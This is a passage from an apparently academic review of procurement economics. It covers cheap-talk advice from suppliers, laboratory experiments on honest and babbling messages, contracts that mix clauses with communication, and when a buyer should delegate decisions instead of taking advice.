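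Another possible cause was that the suppliers failed to coordinate, since each of the three may have doubted that the others would be honest. To test this, Onderstal and Yang recruited 40 more students in September 2021 and repeated the treatment, but showed the buyer only one supplier's recommendation, which the computer picked at random. The suppliers named X 33.1% of the time, slightly less than before, and buyers earned 148.77 on average, down from 151.57.

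So the failure doesn't depend on having several advisers. But suppliers in the follow-up still had little reason to think about their advice. Moving the project one step closer to X is worth only about 2.5 points to an average supplier before the auction, and each supplier in the follow-up had only a one-in-three chance that the buyer would see its message. A buyer who consulted a single known supplier, such as the one that built her last system, would give that supplier a stronger reason to think about its answer.

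### Other experiments find too much truth

This failure is surprising because subjects in cheap talk experiments usually communicate more than theory predicts, a pattern economists call *overcommunication*. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's model and found that senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have.

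The participants were mostly UCLA undergraduates, according to Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), the working version of the article. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver did best by matching the number, and the sender did best if the action exceeded the number by a known bias *b*. No two participants played together more than once. The table shows how closely messages and actions correlated with the true number, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation).

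| Bias *b* | Message and true number, predicted | Message and true number, observed | Action and true number, predicted | Action and true number, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, but the messages still carried information, and they carried no less after 31 rounds of practice. Senders were more honest than the equilibrium predicts, but this did not make receivers better off. Receivers averaged 65.84 points at this bias, less than the 71.59 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Some receivers believed senders who were exaggerating.

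Part of the contrast with procurement arises because, where the theory predicts complete honesty, people can only be less honest than predicted. Cai and Wang's senders also fell short at the smallest bias, but their correlation was still 0.92, whereas it was close to zero for the suppliers who advised early in the misaligned setting. Also, in the two procurement treatments where the theory predicts babbling, Onderstal and Yang found almost none of the extra honesty that Cai and Wang's results would lead one to expect.

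Several differences in design may contribute. Suppliers in the procurement experiment could stay silent, and between 13% and 20% did in the three treatments without useful advice, whereas senders at UCLA had to claim something. The number of states may also matter. The procurement experiment had three locations, and *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese participants, again found overcommunication, but its results were closer to equilibrium with three states than with five.

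The biggest difference is probably how hard it was to see what honesty would earn. Cai and Wang's senders could look up their payoff from each action in a table. A supplier giving early advice had to work out how its message would change the location, how the location would change every supplier's cost, and how those costs would affect the winner's margin in a later auction. In the misaligned setting, X is also where the supplier's own costs are highest. A supplier who considered its costs but forgot that the price would rise with them would have concluded that lying was profitable.

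*Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) offers some support for this reading. It compares two explanations of overcommunication, a taste for honesty and differences in how far people reason ahead. The vast majority of truthful messages in its strategic treatments were best responses to the senders' beliefs, so people mostly told the truth when they expected to benefit from it. Suppliers who expect the buyer to ignore them don't have that reason to be truthful.

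Senders don't always overcommunicate. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private biases advised one receiver, and communication broke down over time as both exaggerated more and more. These rival advisers with hidden motives resemble bidders more closely than Cai and Wang's single sender with a known bias does. Frechette (2017) reported that senders conveyed too little information when their messages were unverifiable, in an experiment that also varied how far senders could commit in advance.

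### Noise as an explanation

Onderstal and Yang account for the failed prediction with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players make errors and costlier errors are rarer. A supplier who expects to earn *U* from a message sends it with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*λU*)

The parameter *λ* measures how strongly the supplier responds to earnings. When *λ* is zero, the supplier picks messages at random, and as *λ* grows, the supplier gets closer to always choosing the message that earns it the most. Onderstal and Yang estimated *λ* at 0.54 from the suppliers' messages in the misaligned treatment with early advice. At that value, a supplier sends one message 1.7 times as often as another that earns it one point less.

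Suppose that all three suppliers say "Left". With *λ* at 0.54, Onderstal and Yang calculate that the buyer should put the probability that X is Left at 0.45, Middle at 0.29 and Right at 0.26. She can expect 225 points if she builds at X and 95 fewer for each step away from it (120 in value less 25 saved on the price). Her expected profits are therefore

Middle: 225 − 95 × (0.45 + 0.26) = 158

Left: 225 − 95 × (0.29 + 2 × 0.26) = 148

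The buyer does better to stay at Middle even though every supplier has told her to go left. Moving from Middle to Left brings her one step closer to X if X is Left and one step further away otherwise, so she should move only if she thinks the probability of Left is above 50%. Unanimous advice raises it from 33% to only 45%. If she ignores unanimous advice, she ignores weaker advice too, so the suppliers have no reason to choose their messages carefully. Onderstal and Yang conclude that no informative equilibrium exists at this level of noise, only babbling.

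The argument convincingly explains why a group that had started to babble would continue. It is less clear whether the argument explains why the messages were so noisy in the first place, because the noise parameter *λ* is estimated from those same messages. Near-random messages produce a low *λ*, which then implies near-random messages. The estimate also takes as given the behavior of the buyers in this treatment, who hardly listened.

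How readily a buyer follows advice affects how careful the suppliers are, even if *λ* stays the same. Suppose the other two suppliers pick among the four messages at random. If the buyer acts only on unanimous advice, one supplier's "Left" matters only when both of the others say "Left", which happens one time in 16. If she follows any two matching recommendations, it matters six times as often. The reward for honesty is then six times as large, so the messages become clearer. The belief of only 45% after three matching messages seems to depend on the buyer being hard to persuade.

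Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) raised a broader version of this worry in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They proved that without further assumptions about the errors, the theory can match any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game (one written as a table of strategies and payoffs). In an earlier version of the paper, they called a good fit, as researchers usually measure it, "uninformative". Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accepted that data can contradict the theory only if the errors are restricted.

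Onderstal and Yang's version does have such restrictions. It uses a fixed formula with one free parameter, so it could have failed, for instance if suppliers had systematically preferred messages that earned them less. It also assumes that all suppliers are equally noisy, which may be too simple. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) rejected the theory in pooled data from a series of simple games, but could not reject noisy best responses for more than half of the individual players.

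A fairer test applies the estimate to a treatment that was not used to produce it. After an auction in the aligned setting, the average winner loses about 22.5 points for each step away from X. If the buyer follows its advice, a winner with *λ* at 0.54 should almost never recommend the wrong location, and only 0.4% did. The 5.4% who made no recommendation are harder to explain with the formula. The account passes this test, but the test is weak because values of *λ* less than half as large would predict nearly the same behaviour.

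Onderstal and Yang argue that the suppliers' choices were noisy because early advice is a complex task. They note that their *λ* estimate of 0.54 is low compared with other experiments, including Cai and Wang's estimate of 2.00. The comparison is shaky because *λ* depends on the unit of payoff. A supplier's point was worth one yuan, or about 14 US cents, so the same estimate per dollar would be about 3.9. Cai and Wang's result also depended on where they started their calculation. They started from honest messages because the calculation settled on babbling when they started from random ones. The same theory can therefore fit experiments with either too much or too little truth-telling.

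Raising the suppliers' stakes would help distinguish between the explanations. If noise keeps early advice from working, then paying suppliers ten times as much per point should make their messages clearer and the buyer more willing to follow them. If suppliers misunderstand how the location affects their margin, larger payments alone would help less than showing them what they would earn at each location. Experienced bidders might not need to be shown. The students in Onderstal and Yang's experiment may have learned to bid well, but they had only a couple of hours to discover that a costly specification can benefit the winner.

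## When the principal learns what she wants later: contract clauses or messages

So far the supplier has known the right specification and the buyer has had to ask for it. In many projects, the buyer learns what she wants only after she has hired someone. A company that orders custom software may learn halfway through the work that demand for its products has shifted, and a property owner's needs may change while the builders are on site. The developer or builder still does the work, so the buyer has to tell them what she now wants. She can include contract clauses that specify what to do in particular circumstances, or leave some circumstances out of the contract and send a message when one of them arises.

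Blume and colleagues modelled this choice in *Incomplete contracts versus communication* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2022), the final version of the paper that supplied the earlier distinction between gaps and coarse clauses. The principal in their model cannot wait to sign until she knows what she wants, because hiring takes time and the agent may need training before it can start.

The state of the world lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's ideal action equals the state. The principal's ideal action is higher by a fixed bias *b*. For example, a client who pays a flat fee may want a more elaborate system than the developer would choose to build. This is Crawford and Sobel's model with the principal as the sender, so she, rather than the agent, has a reason to exaggerate.

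The principal writes a contract with at most *K* clauses before she learns the state. Each clause names a range of states and a single action for the agent to take throughout that range. In the slides for a talk on the model, Blume, Deimen and Inoue's *Information Processing* (2020), the principal then privately learns the state. If a clause covers it, she issues the instruction in that clause and the agent has to follow it. If the state falls in a gap, she recommends an action and the agent does as it likes. A court can check afterwards whether the right clause was applied and obeyed, but not what the principal said about a gap.

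A contract clause gives the principal the action she likes best for a range of states as a whole, but that action is the same for every state in the range. A message can reflect the state more closely, but the agent then chooses the action it likes best.

### Three states and one clause

A numerical version of the earlier three-state example shows how much each possible clause is worth. The states 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. The agent wants the action to equal the state, and the principal wants it to be 0.7 higher. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action that party wants.

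Without a contract, the principal cannot credibly report all three states. In state 0 she wants 0.7, so she would report 1, because the agent would then take 1, which is only 0.3 too high, instead of 0, which is 0.7 too low. In state 1 she would report 2 for the same reason. She can convey at most whether the state is 0. The agent then takes 0 if she says it is and 1.5 otherwise. She has no reason to lie in state 0, because 1.5 is 0.8 away from what she wants and 0 is only 0.7 away.

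Now suppose a clause fixes the action at 1.7 in state 1. In state 0, telling the truth gets her an action 0.7 too low, but the only lie left gets her an action of 2, which is 1.3 too high. In state 2 she wants 2.7, so she prefers to tell the truth there too. The agent can therefore believe both reports.

A clause on state 0 gives her exactly what she wants in that state but doesn't make her messages about the other two credible. In state 1 she would still claim that the state was 2, so the agent ignores her and takes action 1.5 in both states. With a clause on state 2, she has the same problem in states 0 and 1.

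| Contract | Agent's action in states 0, 1 and 2 | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.657 |
| Clause on state 0 | 0.7, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.493 |
| Clause on state 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.7 | 0.493 |
| Clause on state 1 | 0, 1.7, 2 | 0.327 |
| One clause for states 1 and 2 | 0, 2.2, 2.2 | 0.330 |

The coarse clause in the last row does almost as well as the clause on state 1, and it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because the agent knows that the state is 0 whenever the clause does not apply. If the agent ignored the principal's messages, her average loss would rise to 0.993 with the clause on state 1 but stay at 0.330 with the coarse clause. A principal with any doubt about being believed should therefore choose the coarse clause here.

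For a general bias *b*, the principal loses 2*b*²/3 under the clause on state 1, as long as she reports the other two states truthfully, and (*b*² + 0.5)/3 under the coarse clause. The coarse clause is better for her when *b* exceeds about 0.71. If *b* is below 0.5, she can report all three states truthfully without any clause.

### Which cases to write down

Blume and colleagues proved three results that hold for many kinds of preferences and distributions of states. The best contract uses every clause available, because the principal can always split a clause in two and give more precise instructions without disturbing her messages about other states. As the number of clauses grows, the gaps shrink towards zero, because many narrow clauses can bring her close to her ideal action everywhere, whereas the bias limits how precise her messages can be. If instead the bias shrinks and the number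 of clauses is fixed, the gaps grow to cover nearly all states, because talk becomes nearly exact while the clauses remain coarse.

When all states are equally likely and losses are quadratic, the best contract covers every state if the number of clauses, *K*, is at least 1/(2*b*). Otherwise it leaves gaps in which the principal can get at least two different actions by talking. With a bias of *b* = 1/3, the threshold is 1.5, so the best contract leaves gaps with one clause but not with two.

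At this bias, talk without a contract conveys nothing, and the principal's average loss is 0.194. A single clause that covers every state reduces it to 0.083. The best single clause covers only the states from 0.157 to 0.843 and requires the agent to take 0.833. In the remaining states, the principal reports "low" or "high", and the agent responds with about 0.08 or 0.92. This reduces her loss to 0.062. A second clause would help her much more than leaving these gaps does. If each clause covered half of the states, her loss would be 0.021.

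The wide gaps between the available actions discourage the principal from exaggerating. In state 0.15 she wants an action of about 0.48 and would exaggerate a little if she could, but the contract has removed all the slightly higher reports. She can say "low" and get 0.08 or say "high" and get 0.92. She says "low" because 0.92 is slightly further from what she wants.

Clauses can therefore let the principal say more. Without them, a bias of 1/20 allows three informative messages, as in the supplier's case worked earlier. With enough clauses in the right places, it allows ten. Any two actions she can get by talking must still be at least 2*b* apart. Some of the states in which the agent takes an action *y* lie at or above *y*. In those states she wants at least *y* + *b*, so she would switch to any message that got her an action less than 2*b* higher. Ten is the most that any contract can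 allow at this bias, and a contract that allows ten need not be the best one for her.

Clauses also help even out the lengths of the intervals covered by different messages. Without a contract, the intervals get longer as the state increases, and the long ones do the most harm because the loss from not knowing the exact state grows with the cube of an interval's length. With a bias of 1/6 and two clauses, the best contract covers the states from 0.101 to 0.449 and from 0.551 to 0.899. That leaves three gaps of about 0.10, each covered by one message. When the bias is small enough and the principal has more than three clauses, the best contract splits them into at least two blocks with talk in between.

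Blume and colleagues also varied the bias and the probabilities to see which states the clause would cover. With one clause and a bias that rises slowly from 1/3 to 11/30 across the scale, the clause moves up to cover states from 0.183 to 0.905. If the bias instead rises to 13/30, the clause covers every state above 0.284. The clause also moves up if high states are more likely than low ones. A buyer can apply this by writing clauses for cases that are common or contested and leaving rare or uncontroversial ones to conversation.

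### Employment and the range of authority

Many work contracts name no circumstances. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, distinguished employment contracts from sales contracts and asked when rational parties would prefer employment and what limits they would put on the employer's authority. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe the trade-off he identified. A sales contract specifies the task, while an employment contract lets the employer choose tasks within limits. Employment is therefore more flexible, but the employer may use her power at the worker's expense.

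Blume and Deimen (2025), in *Strategic Information Transmission in the Employment Relationship*, added cheap talk to Simon's theory. In their model, the contract sets a fixed wage and lists the actions the principal may demand, which Simon called her "range of authority". She can demand any listed action in any state. If she wants an unlisted action, she has to persuade the agent. An academic's contract, for example, usually specifies a standard teaching load but leaves the choice of courses open.

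The principal's interests change after she signs. When she writes the contract, she cares about the agent's losses from actions the agent dislikes, because the wage has to make up for them. She stops caring about these losses once the wage is fixed. Let *ξ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agent puts on the action, with the rest on the wage. At signing, the principal wants the action in state *t* to be *t* + (1 − *ξ*)*b*, but when she later learns the state, she wants *t* + *b*. If the contract lets her demand high actions, she will demand them more often than she would have wanted at signing, so the agent will insist on a higher wage.

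This can make a short list better than a long one. Suppose the contract lists a low action and a high one, and nobody talks. The principal will switch to the high action at the state *θ* where her ideal, *θ* + *b*, is halfway between the two. The states above *θ* average (1 + *θ*)/2, so at signing her average ideal for those states is (1 + *θ*)/2 + (1 − *ξ*)*b*. Listing the high action pays only if this is above the halfway point, which requires

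(1 − *θ*)/2 > *ξb*

Since *θ* cannot be negative, the high action is never worth listing when *ξb* is 1/2 or more, so the principal does best to list a single action. Blume and Deimen find the same threshold when the list can be any length. Their general proof, which also allows for talk and a limited list, uses a stricter condition that amounts to *ξb* ≥ 1 in this case.

Below the threshold, an unlimited list runs from *b* to 1 + *b*(1 − 2*ξ*). If *b* and *ξ* are both 0.5, the principal may demand anything from 0.5 to 1. In the higher states she will want more than that, up to 1.5, but she gives up those demands to keep the wage down.

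When the number of listed actions is limited, the best list either has at most two actions or falls short of the limit by at most two. Blume and colleagues' principal instead always uses every clause available to her. Each of her clauses applies only in certain states, so she cannot invoke it whenever it suits her.

Listed actions also help the parties talk by dividing the states into what Blume and Deimen call *topics*. The parties can discuss each topic without affecting what they say about the others. When *ξ* is 0.5 and the principal may list two actions, she lists roughly 0.33 and 0.70 if the bias is small. At a bias of 0.02 she can get six further actions by talking, compared with five without a contract, and at a bias of 0.0005 she can get 53 instead of 32. The best contract makes the topics roughly equal in size. At a bias of 0.5 she still lists two actions but the parties no longer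 talk, and at 2.5 she lists only one.

### Why buyers leave specifications incomplete

In both models, writing is free up to a limit and impossible beyond it. Real buyers can usually specify more if they pay for it. In Bajari and Tadelis (2001), *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, the buyer bears the cost of a comprehensive design, and a less complete design makes costly renegotiation more likely. A fixed price gives the supplier a reason to keep its costs down but makes later changes harder to agree. A cost-plus contract, which reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, makes changes easier but gives the supplier less reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis find that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects. The working version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), adds that producing in-house is better than buying for more complex products.

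The advice a buyer asks for after the award relies on a fixed price, but Bajari and Tadelis recommend reimbursing the supplier's costs on complex projects, where she needs the advice most.

Late changes can be expensive even in routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that adapting highway paving contracts cost, on average, about ten percent of the winning bid. They found that private information and local market power, the usual concerns of auction theory, caused much smaller distortions. The estimates depend on their model of how firms bid, but the comparison suggests a buyer should worry about the quality of the specification at least as much as the price.

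Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied private building contracts awarded in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Their analysis suggests that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex, designs are incomplete and few bidders are available. Auctions may also stifle communication, so the buyer designs the project without the contractor's expertise. Private buyers choose how to award their contracts, so the data are evidence of what buyers find useful, not a controlled comparison of auctions and negotiations.

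A buyer may also leave a specification vague because of how courts assign blame. De Chiara (2018), in *Courts' Decisions, Cooperative Investments, and Incomplete Contracts*, reviews American cases about defective designs. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who had followed the buyer's plans was not responsible for defects in them. Later cases limited this protection to *design specifications*, which tell the contractor how to do the work, and excluded *performance specifications*, which state only the result the buyer wants. Many contracts mix the two, so courts look at how much freedom the contractor really had. In a case about a marina, the government terminated the contract after the contractor fell behind, but the court overturned the termination because the government had required a material that led to changes and delay.

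In De Chiara's model, a more detailed specification makes a design failure less likely, but if the design does fail, the court is more likely to blame the buyer. The supplier then has less to fear from a failure and puts less effort into improving the design. To keep the supplier careful, the buyer specifies less than would be efficient, but the supplier still puts in too little effort. Both the detail and the effort come closer to the efficient level when courts enforce the contract's allocation of responsibility, as De Chiara says courts tend to do in Britain and Canada. The cases establish how American courts assign liability, but the vaguer specifications are a prediction of the model.

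### Payments, language and courts

Blume and colleagues assume that no payment depends on what the agent does. This assumption matters because a price for changes can make the principal honest. In the three-state example, claiming a state one step too high reduces her loss by 0.40 in states 0 and 1. If she had to pay slightly more than that for each step up, she would tell the truth in every state. The charge must stay below 2.40, or she would understate what she needs.

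Honest reports alone would not get the principal the actions she wants, since the agent would still match the state and she would lose 0.49 each time. If the agent returned the expected charges to her through a lower fixed fee, her loss would be smaller than with no contract (0.657) but larger than with a clause on state 1 (0.327). Blume and Deimen find that when the principal can list as many actions as she likes, a wage that rises by 2*ξb* for each unit of the action leads her to demand exactly what she would have wanted at signing, which makes talk unnecessary. The case for combining clauses with cheap talk is therefore strongest where pay is hard to adjust to the task, as with a salaried employee.

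The model assumes that the principal and agent understand each other perfectly, which seems reasonable for a researcher and her laboratory technician. But two firms working together for the first time may mean different things by "scalable" or "secure", so the agent may misunderstand a message about a gap even when both want it to succeed. A clause clear enough for an outsider would also be easier for the agent to understand, so new partners have more reason to write clauses than the model implies.

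The court has a demanding job in this model. It must be able to tell whether the state fell within a clause, though it doesn't need to establish the exact state. Under the best single clause at a bias of 1/3, the principal would gain by misrepresenting the state in about a third of all cases, and only the prospect of a court's checking stops her. In states from about 0.123 to 0.157, she would like to pretend that the clause applied, because 0.833 is closer to what she wants than 0.08. In states from about 0.544 to 0.843, where the clause does apply, she would rather pretend that it didn't and say "high".

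The three-state example is less fragile because the principal would not want to invoke the clause on state 1 in state 0 or state 2, where 1.7 is further from what she wants than the agent's own choice. So the court only has to make the agent carry out the instruction. Blume and Deimen's employment contract has the same advantage in every case, because the principal may demand a listed action whatever the state.

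Blume and colleagues note that their result about placing clauses between the cases left to talk still holds if the principal and agent switch roles. It therefore applies to the firm that depends on its supplier's knowledge. Suppose the firm wants the action to match the state, and the supplier, who knows the state, wants an action 0.7 higher. A clause that requires action 1 in state 1 leaves the supplier to report whether the state is 0 or 2. The supplier will report truthfully, so the firm gets the right system every time.

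But this clause works only if a court can establish afterwards which system the firm needed. In state 0 the supplier would rather claim state 1, and in state 1 it would rather claim state 2, because either lie leaves it 0.3 from its favourite action instead of 0.7. If the court cannot establish the state, the firm has to rely on unsupported advice or let the supplier decide.

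## Asking for advice or handing over the decision

A firm that lets the supplier settle the specification *delegates* the decision. Under *full delegation*, the supplier may choose any specification. Under *restricted delegation*, the firm rules out some specifications in advance and the supplier chooses among the rest. For example, a firm might let a developer choose any capacity up to 500 users. In both cases, the firm gives up its right to overrule the supplier, which it keeps when it only takes advice.

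Holmström posed the general problem in *On the Theory of Delegation*, a 1980 discussion paper published in 1984. The principal does not tie the agent's pay to its choices, so she can control them only through the set of actions she permits. A larger set lets the agent use more of what it knows, but it may include the choices that would hurt her most.

The firm would get the same systems as in the three-message equilibrium worked out earlier if it let the supplier choose only among the sizes 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) credits Holmström with showing that communication is equivalent to restricting the agent's actions. If the principal answers each message with a single action, the best restricted delegation is therefore at least as good for her as the best advice. It can be much better, because she can permit sizes that no cheap-talk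 equilibrium would support.

### What a small bias costs

The table uses the earlier case, in which the supplier always wants a system 0.05 larger than the one that suits the firm. The losses under delegation were calculated from the model, not taken from published work.

| Arrangement | Size of the system when *t* suits the firm best | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.500 | 0.0833 |
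| Best cheap talk | 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733 | 0.0159 |
| Full delegation | *t* + 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.95 | *t* + 0.05, but never above 0.95 | 0.0023 |

Under full delegation, the supplier misses the firm's ideal by *b* in every state, so the firm loses *b*². With a cap at *c*, the supplier gets its own favourite size in states below *c* − *b* and chooses *c* in all higher ones. The firm then loses

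*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3

This loss is smallest at *c* = 1 − *b*, where it equals *b*² − 4*b*³/3. With a bias of 0.05, the cap is 0.95 and constrains the supplier whenever *t* is above 0.90. Those states average 0.95, so the firm would choose the same size if it knew only that *t* was above 0.90. The cap matters in just a tenth of states and saves little. With a bias of 1/4, it would cut the loss from delegation by a third.

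Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares full delegation with cheap talk. According to the summary in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (2026), delegation is better when both parties know the bias and it is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A small bias distorts advice much more than it distorts decisions, because even a slightly biased adviser has to be vague to be believed, while a supplier who makes the decision doesn't need to be believed. In the uniform-quadratic case with bias *b*, the loss from delegation is *b*², while the loss from the best cheap talk is roughly *b*/3. The firm's loss from talk is about six times its loss from delegation when the bias is 1/20, and about 66 times when it is 1/200.

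In this case full delegation beats advice whenever the bias is below 1/4, the range in which the supplier's advice could be informative. Full delegation remains better than an uninformed decision until the bias reaches about 0.29, where *b*² equals 1/12. Capping the supplier's choice keeps delegation better than an uninformed decision up to a bias of 1/2. At that point the best cap is 0.5 and the supplier always chooses it, so the firm does no better than it would by deciding alone.

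The supplier also gains from full delegation, because its loss falls from 0.0184 under the best cheap talk to zero. Before the supplier learns the state, both parties would therefore agree to delegate.

All of this requires the firm to keep its promise not to interfere. A supplier that chooses 0.45 reveals that 0.40 would suit the firm best, and the firm would then like to scale the system back to 0.40. If the firm has kept the right to order changes, the supplier's choice is only a recommendation, so the supplier will start to exaggerate and the two are back to cheap talk.

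Dessein's result also depends on the principal knowing the agent's bias. If the bias varies with something only the agent observes, advice may become more informative, and either asking for advice or delegating can be better. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof add that cheap talk can be better than delegation when the principal has information of her own, or when the agent observes only one of the two dimensions that matter.

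### Delegation before and after an auction

Crawford and Sobel's supplier wants nearly what the firm wants in every state. In Onderstal and Yang's procurement model, suppliers want either exactly the buyer's best location, X, or the location furthest from it, depending on the setting and the timing. Onderstal and Yang studied advice but not delegation, so the delegation figures below are calculations from the parameters of their experiment.

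The buyer earns an expected 225 if the project goes to X and 95 less for each step away from it (60 + 35 in the aligned setting and 120 − 25 in the misaligned one, counting the changes in value and price). A supplier who wants X and may choose the location therefore leaves her with 225. One who wants distance builds two steps away when X is at either end and one step away when X is in the middle, which is 5/3 steps on average. That leaves her with

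225 − 95 × 5/3 = 67

| Setting and moment | Buyer decides after hearing advice, in theory | Suppliers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, before the award | 162 | 67 |
| Aligned, after the award | 225 | 225 |
| Misaligned, before the award | 225 | 225 |
| Misaligned, after the award | 162 | 67 |

Delegation never earns the buyer more than advice here. When the suppliers want X, they say so and she follows their advice, so handing over the decision adds nothing. When they want distance, she can ignore them and build at Middle, which is worth 162. Keeping the decision protects her if she has misjudged the suppliers' interests or asked at the wrong moment. If she had to choose between delegating and deciding without advice, delegation would gain her 63 when the suppliers want X and lose her 95 when they don't, so she should delegate only if she is at least 60% sure that they want X.

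Restricting the winner's options does not make delegation worthwhile when suppliers want to be far from X. If the winner in the misaligned setting may choose only between Left and Middle, it still picks whichever is further from X, and the buyer gets 98. She does best to permit only Middle, which amounts to deciding for herself. A cap works in Crawford and Sobel's model because the supplier's favourite size rises with the firm's, whereas here the winner picks the worse option for her whenever it has a choice.

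The figures for delegation before the award are based on the assumption that the suppliers settle on one location for everybody and then bid. Many tenders instead ask each supplier for its own design and a price. If the lowest price wins, each supplier will propose the design that is cheapest for it to build, just as a winner would after the award. The buyer then gets 225 in the aligned setting and 67 in the misaligned one, even though the suppliers chose their designs before anyone had won.

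Delegation does have a practical advantage after the award in the aligned setting. If the contract lets the winner choose the location, suppliers don't need to raise their bids in case the buyer ignores their advice.

It is harder to say whether delegation would have helped in the misaligned setting, where early advice failed in the laboratory. Buyers mostly ignored the advice, whereas if one supplier had chosen the location, its choice would always have taken effect. But an average supplier gains only about 2.5 points from a step towards X at that stage, while the buyer loses 95 from a wrong step. The buyer would be relying on this weak incentive and could not correct a careless choice.

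### Managers who could keep, share or give up authority

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof compared advice with delegation in an experiment without an auction. A manager and a worker faced three projects, A, B and C, and only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. Project A was best for both of them in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. The best project earned each of them 80 points in state 1 and 100 in states 2 and 3. The other projects earned them nothing in these states, except that B earned each of them 10 in state 3. In state 4 they preferred different projects. The manager earned 120 from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120.

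The chance of conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the group, and the three states of agreement were equally likely. A manager could keep the decision and hear a message from the worker, or let the worker choose from a list of permitted projects. The formulas in the paper imply these expected profits for the manager:

| Chance of conflict | Worker may choose only A | Worker may choose A or B | Worker may choose any project | Best equilibrium with advice |
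|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50.0 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| 40% | 64.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| 60% | 82.7 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 82.7 |

So the manager should permit three projects when conflict is rare, two when it is fairly common and one when it is likely. When she permits only one, the agent has nothing to decide, and asking for advice doesn't help her either, because building A is her best choice whatever she hears.

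Commitment can raise the manager's expected payoff, as in the 25% case, where all four states are equally likely. Suppose workers claim "C is best" in states 3 and 4. A manager who hears this expects 55 from C and 60 from A, so she builds A. Workers foresee this and claim "B is best" instead. If the manager answers each message with a single project, the most she can expect is 67.5. Under full delegation, she gives up the chance to switch from C to A and expects 72.5.

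Advice can still beat delegation if the manager randomises. In the best equilibrium, she responds to "C is best" by building C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. A worker in the conflict state then expects 80 from claiming C, the same as it gets for certain by claiming B, the compromise, and it sometimes claims B. The manager cannot reproduce this with a list of permitted projects, because a worker who knows the state and may choose for itself has no reason to randomise. The earlier argument that restricted delegation is at least as good as advice fails here.

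The experiment had 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam, in two waves, the first in 2014. They played 20 rounds with advice, 20 with delegation and 20 in which the manager first chose between the two, with a randomly drawn partner each round. The next table compares the manager's actual and predicted gains in the first 40 rounds over what she would earn by always building A.

| Chance of conflict | Advice, best equilibrium | Advice, observed | Delegation, predicted | Delegation, observed |
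|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.1 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 11.3 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 0.0 | −3.5 | 0.0 | −9.5 |

Advice did significantly better than delegation only when the chance of conflict was 40%. At 60%, managers would have done better to ignore the workers, but many gave them too much freedom. When managers had to delegate, only 42% permitted a single project, while 13% permitted all three. They were right to give more freedom when conflict was less likely, and 66% permitted all three projects when the chance was 25%. Workers mostly used their freedom in their own interest. In the conflict state, those who could choose any project picked C at least three quarters of the time.

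There was little sign that restrictions provoked workers. A worker limited to A or B in state 3 could punish the manager by picking A, which lost each of them 10 points, but workers did this in at most 10% of cases.

When managers could choose, they kept the decision in 63%, 65% and 71% of rounds as the chance of conflict rose, but the trend was not statistically significant. In the second wave, they also played ten rounds in which the only alternative was full delegation. There they kept the decision 85% of the time at a 40% chance of conflict and 94% at a 60% chance. Managers were much more willing to delegate when they could restrict the worker.

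Workers who gave advice told the truth more than 90% of the time in each state of agreement. In the conflict state, only 2% to 12% admitted the conflict or declined to advise, and nearly all the others claimed that B or C was best. Honesty in the states of agreement requires little goodwill. In state 2, a worker earns 100 if the manager believes that B is best and nothing if she builds A, so even a small chance of being believed gives the worker a reason to tell the truth. Workers could see this incentive far more easily than suppliers could see the reward for honest early advice in procurement, which probably explains part of the contrast.

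A buyer may also learn slightly more by asking what her situation is than by asking what to buy, though most workers lied either way. When the chance of conflict was 40%, workers who could only make statements about the state told the truth about a conflict 15.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for workers who could only recommend a project. The difference was smaller and not significant when the chance was 60%.

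The comparison across levels of conflict is weakened because the 25% chance appeared only in the first wave and the 60% chance only in the second, and the two waves had somewhat different rules. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof therefore also compared groups within each wave. Most of the patterns held, although the drop in the number of permitted projects between a 40% and a 60% chance was not significant on its own.

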